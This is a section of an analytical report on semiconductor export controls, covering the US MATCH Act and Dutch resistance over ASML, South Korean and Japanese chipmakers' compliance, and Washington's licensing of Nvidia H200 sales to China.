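The list covers all immersion machines, regardless of precision. Servicing is defined to include repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates and training. The countrywide ban exempts plants in China that foreign companies already own, so it would fall on Chinese-owned factories, including those of SMIC, the largest Chinese contract chipmaker, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

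Freifeld reported for Reuters that two weeks after the bill's introduction, its sponsors dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which Lam Research of California and Tokyo Electron of Japan make. They kept the curb on immersion lithography machines, which no American company makes. There is a good security argument for this, since lithography is among the hardest steps for China to replace. It also meant that a leading American company got relief that ASML did not.

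The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. Neither chamber held a separate vote on it. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July the bill's supporters were trying to add it, along with two measures on AI chips, to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to one is much more likely to become law than a standalone bill.

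On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. They had also softened the servicing rule, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. On 8 December, however, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the bill too broad. Gallego expects enough support in Congress to keep restricting exports of advanced chip technology to China, but said the MATCH Act might be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time.

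### The sponsors' case

The MATCH Act's sponsors argue that China builds its chip industry with machines it cannot make, and that allied governments still allow it to buy and maintain them. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast says, "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips", and he expects that to remain true for years. Baumgartner calls the current gaps "back doors".

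Most existing controls name particular companies, which Ricketts criticizes as a "patchwork" that Beijing evades with front companies (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). A countrywide ban would remove the need to work out who is behind each buyer. The argument for stopping service is that a plant can go on making chips for years with machines bought before a ban if ASML maintains them.

China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking tools in 2024, which was 39 per cent of the main suppliers' revenue, according to House Select Committee on China figures reported in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. That total covers American and Japanese suppliers as well as ASML, and includes much equipment for ordinary chips.

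The sponsors also make a commercial argument. Ricketts says that American restrictions are stricter than those of close allies and that the status quo "puts American companies last". Kim also wants to level the competitive landscape. The bill would extend American controls to the same chipmaking machines when they are made in the United States, so Washington is not asking allies to follow a rule from which it has excused its own companies. Its record on AI chips is less consistent, since it still licenses some Nvidia sales to China case by case, and European governments can see that.

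### From quiet lobbying to open refusal

The Dutch cabinet first objected in measured terms. In written answers to a member of parliament on 12 May, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that every country is responsible for its own export-control law and that the cabinet opposed the bill's extraterritorial effect (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen*, 2026). He added that the EU's regulation on dual-use goods is neutral between countries and that officials judge each application on its merits, while the bill requires refusals for China as a whole. This difference may matter less than he suggested, because the bill as introduced in April would accept other policies "having the same practical effect".

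In June Sjoerdsma went to Washington to see Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress. He told Bloomberg that taking such concerns to Congress was "exceptional" for him, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). Sterling and Alper reported for Reuters in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* that he did not want good cooperation to become "cooperation by force". On the same trip he signed Pax Silica. Gore-Langton explains that the cabinet wanted to look like a reliable partner so that Congress would accept the existing restrictions on ASML as sufficient.

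The approach did not get the bill withdrawn, and the Dutch tone hardened in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported that the government had told Politico the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that it went "way too far", according to a Reuters report cited by Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. "We will not simply be told what to do," he said. If Congress adopted the act, the Dutch government would ask the American administration not to enforce it. His immediate aim was to remove it from the defence bill.

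Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position when EU trade ministers met on 30 November, according to a Politico report that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, relayed in *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, told Bloomberg that all the EU's instruments remained available but that France would not act impulsively. Since 2023 those instruments have included a law that allows trade countermeasures against economic coercion.

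Šefčovič also said that "there is no leakage" from Europe's controls. The sponsors, Ricketts and Baumgartner, would disagree, but he was defending the enforcement of European rules, while their main complaint is that those rules allow too much. ASML can keep supplying a Chinese plant while obeying every Dutch licence.

On 2 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" at a joint appearance in Paris with President Emmanuel Macron, according to a Reuters report that Chen cites. Macron said that Europe "must show solidarity when a member state is subjected to economic pressure". Members of the Dutch parliament wrote to American lawmakers that week, warning that Washington could undermine the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Jetten then announced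 a direct appeal to Congress, and Sjoerdsma was due back in Washington on 9 and 10 December.

### Why the Netherlands complied for seven years and now objects

In 2019 the promise kept ASML from delivering one machine. The security benefit, B in the inequality S + B + P > w × L, was large, because no other company could supply such a machine and a single Dutch licence would have ended the ban. The 2023 rules should have cost ASML more, but its sales to China rose by more than €4 billion that year. The loss L was therefore close to zero in practice, and almost any reason to comply was enough. The Dutch cabinet had several, since it shared part of the American concern about China's army and ASML could not build its machines without American parts.

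If €9.5 billion was 29 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025, the total was about €33 billion, and a fifth of that, the amount at risk in 2026, is roughly €6.5 billion a year. The Dutch business newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad puts the sales at risk higher, at up to $9 billion, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Using the lower figure and the political weight of 1.5 from the earlier invented example, the Dutch government would value the loss at nearly €10 billion a year. The true L is smaller, because these are sales rather than profits and ASML could offer some of the machines to other customers, but it is still far larger than anything the earlier rules cost.

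Little has appeared to offset it. The original bill required American officials to assess incentives for allies but provided none, so S is close to zero. B is smaller than it was for EUV, because China already has many immersion machines and the best models already require a Dutch licence. Sjoerdsma's cabinet describes its approach as "surgical", which implies it sees little benefit in banning the rest.

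If the United States cut ASML off from American parts and stopped its production for a year, the loss would be around €33 billion. A three-in-ten chance of that would be enough to outweigh the Dutch loss from ending the sales. But the cut-off would also deprive TSMC, Samsung and Intel of new machines during an AI boom, so the US government would probably choose a milder penalty, as it did when it narrowed its penalties within about a week during the pipeline dispute. ASML's managers may fear American law more than the Dutch government does, and could stop the sales whatever the government decides.

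Dutch ministers have objected mostly to the method, and in 2024 the government adopted a tighter rule once it could administer it. But method can't be the whole reason, because the Netherlands could make the bill harmless by refusing the same licences under its own law, and it has not offered to. Reuters reported in June that the two governments also disagreed on whether ASML should sell and service some of its less advanced machines in China at all.

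Fear of Chinese retaliation is another reason for the Dutch government not to impose the ban itself. In 2025 it took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, and within weeks carmakers around the world were short of them. China's commerce ministry has warned that the American bills would "severely disrupt" chip supply, according to The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment*. If the Netherlands imposed the ban, Beijing could hold it responsible. If Washington imposed it over Dutch protests, ASML would lose the same sales, but the Dutch government could tell Beijing that it had objected.

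But once an American rule is in force, ASML would lose the Chinese sales whether or not the Netherlands aligned, and aligning would at least return licensing decisions to the Dutch government, as in 2024. On that reasoning, Dutch resistance should be strongest before the bill passes and weaken afterwards. Sjoerdsma's threats so far fit this pattern, since he has said only that he would ask Washington not to enforce the act. That is a much weaker response than the orders Britain and France gave their companies during the pipeline dispute.

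## South Korea and Japan: chipmakers with plants and customers in China

South Korea's two big chipmakers own factories in China and need American machines to keep them competitive. Japan's position is closer to the Dutch one, because its toolmakers sell to Chinese plants and its government decides on their export licences. Both countries grew rich under developmental states and still subsidise their leading chip companies. Both have mostly gone along with American controls.

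### The memory beside the processor

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips, usually eight or more, connected by vertical wires through the silicon and mounted within millimetres of the processor. Ordinary memory sits farther away and has far fewer connections, so an AI chip relying on it would spend much of its time waiting for data. Two of the three main HBM makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are Korean, so any control on AI chips needs the cooperation of Korean manufacturers.

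The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that advanced AI models need the memory capacity and bandwidth HBM provides. The rule covers stacks made in South Korea because the factories there use American technology. BIS's *Revisions/Additions to* (2024), a set of slides for exporters, describes an exception for slower HBM. A company based in the United States or a friendly country may sell it to a Chinese buyer without applying for a licence, but not through a distributor. In many cases, a packaging company that mounts the memory on a processor must return the finished product to the seller, who then delivers it. Some banned HBM has reached China from South Korea anyway, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole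 to bring banned HBM*.

The HBM control has probably cost the Korean firms little so far, because memory is scarce worldwide and Nvidia and other American customers will buy what Samsung and SK Hynix are barred from selling to China. So L, the champion's lost income in the earlier inequality, is probably small. The control would cost the firms more if the AI boom faded.

### Factories in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian

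The Korean factories in China make other kinds of memory. In Xi'an, Samsung makes NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off. SK Hynix makes DRAM, the working memory of ordinary computers, in Wuxi, and makes NAND in Dalian at a plant it bought from Intel.

The American rules of October 2022 could have cut these plants off from new American machines. Washington first gave the plants a one-year waiver, then made it open-ended in 2023 by listing them as "validated end-users". According to BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), suppliers can ship approved goods to a listed plant under one general authorisation instead of a licence for each shipment.

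On 29 August 2025 the Trump administration ended the arrangement, effective 31 December. BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) notes that no American-owned plant in China had the same privilege, so the United States had in effect excused its allies' companies from a rule that bound its own. BIS said it would grant licences to keep existing plants running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. It expected about 1,000 extra applications a year and fewer than 500 hours of paperwork. The ban on upgrades mattered most, because a memory plant that cannot upgrade falls behind within a few years. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, called the American move "driven by selfishness".

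The new system turned out to be milder than the announcement. In December 2025 Washington gave both companies a licence to bring in tools for the whole of 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. By October 2026 both were upgrading, and said they were doing so in close consultation with Washington. 凤凰网's *消息称三星、SK海力士升级中国工厂，生产更先进闪存芯片* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives the details:

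- Xi'an makes about 40 per cent of Samsung's NAND. Samsung is converting the plant from chips with about 200 layers of memory cells to chips with 286, which store more data in the same area. It wants to process 40,000 wafers a month this way by December 2027.
- SK Hynix wants to move Dalian from 192 layers to 240 or more, and has approval for up to 240.

Reuters could not establish how many of the necessary tools BIS had licensed. Samsung said it was not adding capacity.

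BIS had a reason to be lenient with the Korean plants, because a strict freeze would have helped YMTC, the Chinese memory maker that American restrictions are meant to hold back. YMTC supplied 38.5 per cent of China's NAND in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, Samsung's share fell from 36 to 33.5 per cent and SK Hynix's from 20 to 17 per cent.

The leniency did not extend to new capacity. SK Hynix wanted to fill an empty part of its Dalian plant with American machines and use the income to help pay for two NAND plants in New York, which its subsidiary Solidigm would build for about $45 billion. The Commerce Department feared that the machines would expand or upgrade production in China, according to *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026). It neither granted nor formally refused the licences, according to *美 상무부, SK하이닉스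 中 다롄 공장 증설용 장비 허가 보류…뉴욕 투자에도 영향* (이, 2026). By early December Solidigm had dropped the New York plan, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026). American officials had restricted chip production in China at the expense of chip investment in the United States, and SK Hynix had complied.

### What Seoul agreed to

South Korea belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and signed both Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration, but it was not part of the 2023 understanding on chipmaking machines. One result appears in BIS's slides on the December 2024 rules, which extended American licensing to many foreign-made tools but largely spared toolmakers in 33 countries. The list includes Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea. BIS describes the listed countries as members of multilateral regimes with the authority to control the key machines. Since South Korea is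 in those regimes, it presumably lacked the domestic rules to control the machines. A country can also escape the American requirement by adopting equivalent controls, which gives Seoul a standing incentive to write its own.

Seoul has mostly resisted American pressure by declining to instruct its companies. When China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's chips in 2023, American officials wanted Samsung and SK Hynix not to supply replacements. A Korean vice-minister said the companies would decide for themselves. The government also lobbied hard for the exemption. Seoul has made few commitments of its own that it could break, because American law directly binds the suppliers of chipmaking machines.

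South Korea's domestic AI programme adds to its dependence on the United States. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by companies such as Naver, LG and SK Telecom, to build large AI models, and promised them computing power and data. That October Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 processors to the government and Korean companies. The government also supports domestic AI chip designers, including Rebellions and FuriosaAI, which want to replace some of those processors. Their chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which gives Korean memory makers another customer at home, but designing and making the chips still requires American software and advanced factories equipped with American tools.

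South Korea has received less for its cooperation than this suggests. *Samsung, SK face new pressure to expand investment in US* (Lee, 2026) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix came under renewed American pressure to build in the United States in July 2026, shortly after they presented a package of domestic investment. The two companies also expected to sign preliminary agreements for plants at a new national chip complex on the site of Gwangju Air Base. The US Trade Representative cited the complex as an example of industrial policy that creates excess capacity, according to *Chipmakers set to sign agreements for Gwangju facilities amid US tariff pressure* (Nam, 2026). The Trade Representative has since proposed duties of up to 25 per cent on Korean goods, noting that two Korean companies hold more than 70 per cent of the world DRAM market. *Trump’s 300% tariff threat piles pressure on Samsung,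 SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports that President Trump has threatened tariffs of up to 300 per cent on companies that do not build factories in the United States.

With these threats, Washington is objecting to South Korea's behaviour as a developmental state, not to a breach of export controls. That weakens the controls, because a penalty encourages compliance only if complying prevents it. Ending the exemption had the same flaw, since BIS did not accuse either company of breaking its terms.

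BIS has also tightened rules that affect Korean firms outside China. In November 2026 it narrowed a fast track that Samsung's contract-manufacturing business and Korean packaging companies had used for chips designed in third countries (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). It aimed to stop Chinese buyers from ordering through shell companies.

### Japan's controls and its falling China sales

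Japan announced its equipment controls in March 2023, two months after its understanding with the United States and the Netherlands, and put them into force that July. They cover 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including machines for lithography, etching, cleaning and depositing thin films. Exporters need a licence for each sale outside a group of 42 friendly countries and territories. The rules do not name China. The economy ministry, METI, decides on the licences and also promotes the industry, as its predecessor MITI did at the time of the Toshiba Machine sale.

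Japanese toolmakers continued to sell heavily to China after the controls took effect. In the second quarter of 2024, almost a year later, China accounted for half of the sales of Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker. By the first quarter of 2026 the share had fallen to 27 per cent, according to Nikkei figures in 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速* (2026). Tokyo Electron and four other big toolmakers together sold ¥1.47 trillion of equipment to China in the year to March 2026, 12 per cent less than the year before and their first fall on record.

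In *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers*, Wang (2026) attributes the fall to China's own equipment industry. China's total spending on chipmaking equipment hardly changed in 2025, at about $49 billion, so other suppliers made the sales that Japan lost. Chinese firms supplied 21 per cent of the equipment for the main stages of chipmaking in 2025, up from 10 per cent in 2021. At the market's present size, that shift is worth about $5 billion a year.

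But Chinese competition cannot fully explain the drop. Chinese firms gained even more ground in testing and packaging equipment, yet the Japanese test-equipment maker Advantest increased its China sales by about 20 per cent (齐, 2026, *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%*). The other companies' sales probably fell partly because Chinese chipmakers had stockpiled equipment in 2023 and 2024 ahead of further bans, as they did with ASML's machines.

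Tougher American limits also pushed China to build its own supply chain, so the controls may have cost Japan more through Chinese substitution than through the licences METI refused.

### Rapidus, and pressure from Beijing

Rapidus, the chipmaker to which the Japanese government has committed the most money, does not depend on China. It was founded in 2022 with money from Toyota, Sony and six other Japanese companies, and is building a factory in Hokkaido to make some of the world's most advanced chips from 2027. By spring 2025 the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion to it, and that November it announced plans to raise the total to about ¥2.9 trillion. Rapidus licenses its manufacturing process from IBM, uses ASML's EUV machines and hopes for American customers. The subsidies therefore give the government another reason to stay on good terms with Washington, whereas Tokyo Electron's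 earnings from China give it a reason to keep the Chinese market open. A forecast based only on the size of a state's chip subsidies would miss this difference.

Beijing has put more visible pressure on Japan than on South Korea. In 2023 it announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, three weeks before the Japanese controls took effect, and in 2024 Chinese officials reportedly threatened retaliation if Japan tightened them. In June 2026 it put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and 20 more on a watchlist (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). In September it began to demand cash deposits of up to 99.2 per cent on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to deposit thin films in chipmaking, calling the deposits an anti-dumping measure. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against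 its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) traces the strain in relations to a remark by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi that Japan's forces might intervene if China attacked Taiwan. The 2026 measures are therefore weak evidence of how China retaliates against Japan's chip controls, although they show that China can hurt Japan's chip industry.

Japanese ministers usually handle American demands in private, so Tokyo's position has to be inferred largely from its actions. Japan has accepted controls it can write and administer itself, and in December 2024 it obtained relief from American licensing requirements for its toolmakers. The MATCH Act would take that relief away from any ally that did not meet its requirements. The bill's sponsors have exempted Tokyo Electron's cryogenic etching tools from the countrywide ban, but not Nikon's immersion machines.

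### Dependence or low cost?

Both countries fit Solingen's logic, under which dependence on American technology outweighs the influence of a large national champion. Samsung, SK Hynix and Rapidus would all struggle to keep an advanced factory running without American tools and support. The United States also stations about 28,500 troops in South Korea and more than 50,000 in Japan, but it is hard to separate their effect from that of technological dependence. The Netherlands also relies on American protection, through NATO, yet it publicly opposes the MATCH Act.

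The rival explanation is that South Korea and Japan complied because it cost them little. The Korean plants in China were exempt until 2026, and Japan's control list left enough equipment legal to sell that its sales boomed. If low cost were the only reason the two governments complied, their compliance should have weakened once the cost rose.

For South Korea, this began on 31 December 2025. Samsung and SK Hynix applied for licences and consulted Washington about their upgrades, and SK Hynix left the space at Dalian empty when the licences did not come. Global Times urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure, but the South Korean government did not take up their cause as the Dutch government has taken up ASML's. That favours the dependence explanation, but it is only a moderate test, because the annual licences preserved most of what the exemption had given and SK Hynix could not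 legally have obtained the machines anyway.

Samsung and SK Hynix are reducing their exposure to both the United States and China. They began testing etching machines from the Chinese firm AMEC for their Chinese plants about two years ago, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly test AMEC tools* (Wang, 2026). Elsewhere, they are replacing some Chinese tools with Korean and American ones in case Washington objects to the Chinese ones, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls* (Chen, 2026). If the Chinese machines prove good enough, Washington will have less power over the plants in Xi'an and Dalian, but its power over HBM made in South Korea will not shrink.

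Japan has not yet faced a comparable test. Its toolmakers' sales to China grew after 2023, and their later fall had little to do with METI's refusals. Low cost therefore explains most of Japan's record so far, while dependence better explains South Korea's behavior in 2026.

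## The United States and Nvidia

South Korea and Japan have mostly followed rules that American officials wrote. Since 2025, those officials have repeatedly loosened the rules for Nvidia. The resulting American sales make other countries' restraint less effective.

The first American controls, in October 2022, stopped Nvidia from selling China its best data-centre chips. Nvidia designed slower versions, BIS banned those a year later, and Nvidia then designed an even slower chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 per cent in the year to January 2022 to 13 per cent in the year to January 2025. But Nvidia, like ASML, kept growing while complying with the controls, and it grew so fast that its revenue from China still more than doubled, from about $7 billion to $17 billion.

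### Eighteen favoured countries

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended American licensing from China and a few other countries to the whole world. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the rule's three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy without limit. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy nothing. Every other country was in the second tier and could import the equivalent of 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, plus small orders that did not count towards the cap.

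CSIS valued that allocation at about $1.25 billion. BIS measured it in processing power, so the number of chips allowed would fall as chips improved, and the same allowance covered about 13,000 of Nvidia's later GB300. A company in the second tier could get a much larger quota, up to about 320,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, if it met strict security conditions and cut supply-chain ties with China. American cloud companies could build abroad, but had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one second-tier country.

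BIS wanted fewer chips circulating in places from which traders might send them on to China, and it wanted to keep second-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the first tier. Poland and the Baltic states, among Washington's most loyal allies in Europe, were in the second, along with India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. CSIS suggested that some countries had missed the first tier because their export enforcement was weak. It expected resentment and warned that second-tier governments might jointly build a more modest set of AI technologies that did not depend on Washington.

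The European Commission expressed concern on the day of the announcement and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Polish ministers, Nvidia and Oracle also quickly objected. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, according to CSIS.

In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Its reasons included the burden on American companies and the harm to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had put in a second tier. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who oversees BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that he did not think the rule "worth replacing", according to the Reuters report *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026).

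The United States did not break a promise when it dropped the rule, since no ally had changed its law to match it. The withdrawal probably helped US diplomacy, because India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all signed Pax Silica within about a year. But any government that had started to set up a licensing office for the rule would have wasted four months' work.

### From the H20 to the H200

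In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell the H20 in China, which in practice ended sales there, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. By July American officials had assured Nvidia that they would grant the licences promptly, Wccftech reported. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, objected that the H20 had played a significant part in the rise of Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD, its main American rival, would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of such chips in China.

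The payment could not make the H20 any less useful to China's army. Its legal basis was also doubtful, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy a more powerful chip, the H200. By the measure BIS uses, the H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20 and more than three times the limit BIS set in 2022. It is a generation behind the Blackwell chips, which remained banned. Trump wrote in a post quoted by ArcaMax that 25 per cent "will be paid to the United States of America".

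This time officials collected the money through an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes how Nvidia had to bring the chips into the United States and pay a 25 per cent tariff before sending them to China. Officials probably chose this route because a tariff on imports avoids the ban on export taxes.

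BIS put the new policy into a rule in January 2026. Officials would now review applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reports a cap on China's imports at half the number of chips sold in the United States. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) quotes conditions that required Chinese buyers to screen their own customers and an independent U.S. laboratory to test the chips.

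Members of Congress from both parties disliked the change. On 21 January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licences for exports of such chips, Roll Call (2026) reported. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post on X that claimed the bill would handicap the president's ability to position the country against China. His objection was partly about who should control the exports, because a president needs that control to trade access to the chips for something else.

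### Who got the licences

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published BIS's licensing records for Nvidia and AMD chips bound for China, which are normally confidential by law. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that they included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

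All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told Reuters that this raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the applications. Timing partly explains the overlap, because the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). BIS also approved only about a quarter of what companies asked for, though some of the remaining applications may have been pending.

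Mast's committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries in its Chinese sales. The New York Times had already found reasons to doubt some approved companies. 彭 (2026), in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*, summarises the newspaper's investigation of New Matrix, which BIS had cleared to build H200s into servers. Reporters who went to its registered address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, found an empty building with wires hanging in place of lights. The property managers had no record of the company. New Matrix was about 17 months old, and its owner had links to a private equity fund that the United States had blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts thought it might be a cover for companies connected to the fund, but nobody has proved that. The newspaper had raised similar doubts in September about another approved company, Maginfra.

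Although an empty office doesn't prove diversion, it does mean that BIS approved a buyer without checking its premises, which a visitor could do in an afternoon. Japanese officials made a similar mistake in the Toshiba case.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who knew of Kessler's efforts to make staff approve H200 sales faster. Two of them added that he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. Overruling another department is not improper in itself. The Defense, State and Energy Departments review applications, the Commerce Department chairs the committee that settles disagreements, and a department that loses can appeal, ultimately to the president. If the account is accurate, a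 senior official pushed licences through despite American safeguards that Japan lacked in 1981.

### What Nvidia sold

At first, few of the licensed chips reached China. In May 2026 Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy them but none had received any. In July Kessler told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales then rose. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

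CSIS puts the price of the similar H100 at about $25,000. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 96,000 chips, and all 879,000 would cost about $22 billion. The US Treasury's 25% share would have been about $5.5 billion, but it could collect at most $600 million on the sales Nvidia made. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which limits imports to protect its own chipmakers, had not let them in. Those would be worth about $15 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or the 600,000 figure is too high. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

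On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Beijing's import limits had already made the business unreliable, and Congress was pressing for tougher rules. On 16 November BIS had barred Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely. The House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the change in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Harvey Jones, its new chair, told investors that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

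Nvidia thus stopped selling the H200 to China while the American government was still willing to allow the sales. American policy did not change that day, and another chief executive could resume the sales under the same rule.

### The government as shareholder

In August 2025 the United States government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, the largest American company that both designs and manufactures processors. It paid with $8.9 billion in grants that it had awarded to Intel but not yet paid out. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In December 2025 the Commerce Department announced plans to put up to $150 million into xLight, an American start-up developing a new light source for EUV machines, in return for shares.

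Intel earned 29 per cent of its revenue in China in 2024, mostly from ordinary processors that the AI chip controls do not cover. If BIS restricted those too, the government would bear part of the loss as a shareholder. At the price the government paid for its shares, a 10 per cent fall in their value would cost it about $890 million. That is small beside the federal budget, and the minority stake gives officials much less control than Norway had over Kongsberg. The larger problem is that the Commerce Department now holds shares in a chipmaker, promotes American AI exports and decides on export licences. MITI was in a similar position in 1981, though it did not own Toshiba.

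The government owns no part of Nvidia, but the 25 per cent charge gives it an interest in China sales similar to a shareholder's, because each refused licence costs the Treasury money as well as Nvidia. A follower may comply for side payments or from fear of punishment, as well as for its own security. The United States has only its own security benefit as a reason for restraint, since it has nobody to pay it for holding back and, apart from Congress, nobody to punish it.

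China could also offer something in return for each chip Washington released. In July, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into a "bargaining chip". By then BIS had gone nine months without adding a Chinese company to its Entity List, the longest gap in more than a decade. Companies on the list cannot receive American goods without a licence. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held back more than 100 candidates for the list, including DeepSeek, to avoid provoking Beijing. Kessler answered that enforcing the existing list mattered too.

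### Does selling chips to China break faith with allies?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's chip sales to China for years, and told a podcaster in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". The argument is that Chinese developers who buy Nvidia's chips also write their software for them, which makes it expensive to switch to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. On this view, Nvidia gains customers and income that would otherwise help Huawei improve its designs, and Washington can still cut China off later.

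This depends on Chinese companies buying Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's. If they are short of computing power, they will buy both, and American sales will add to the computing power they have. Reuters describes growing demand for AI computing in China, which makes this more likely. In January, Mast argued on security grounds that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia sold its chips freely to the Chinese Communist Party.

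Beijing's behaviour supports part of Huang's case. By November, Chinese officials had kept out most of the chips to reduce dependence on American technology, so they evidently thought buying them would increase it. But a strategy of making China dependent cannot work if the Chinese government can refuse the chips.

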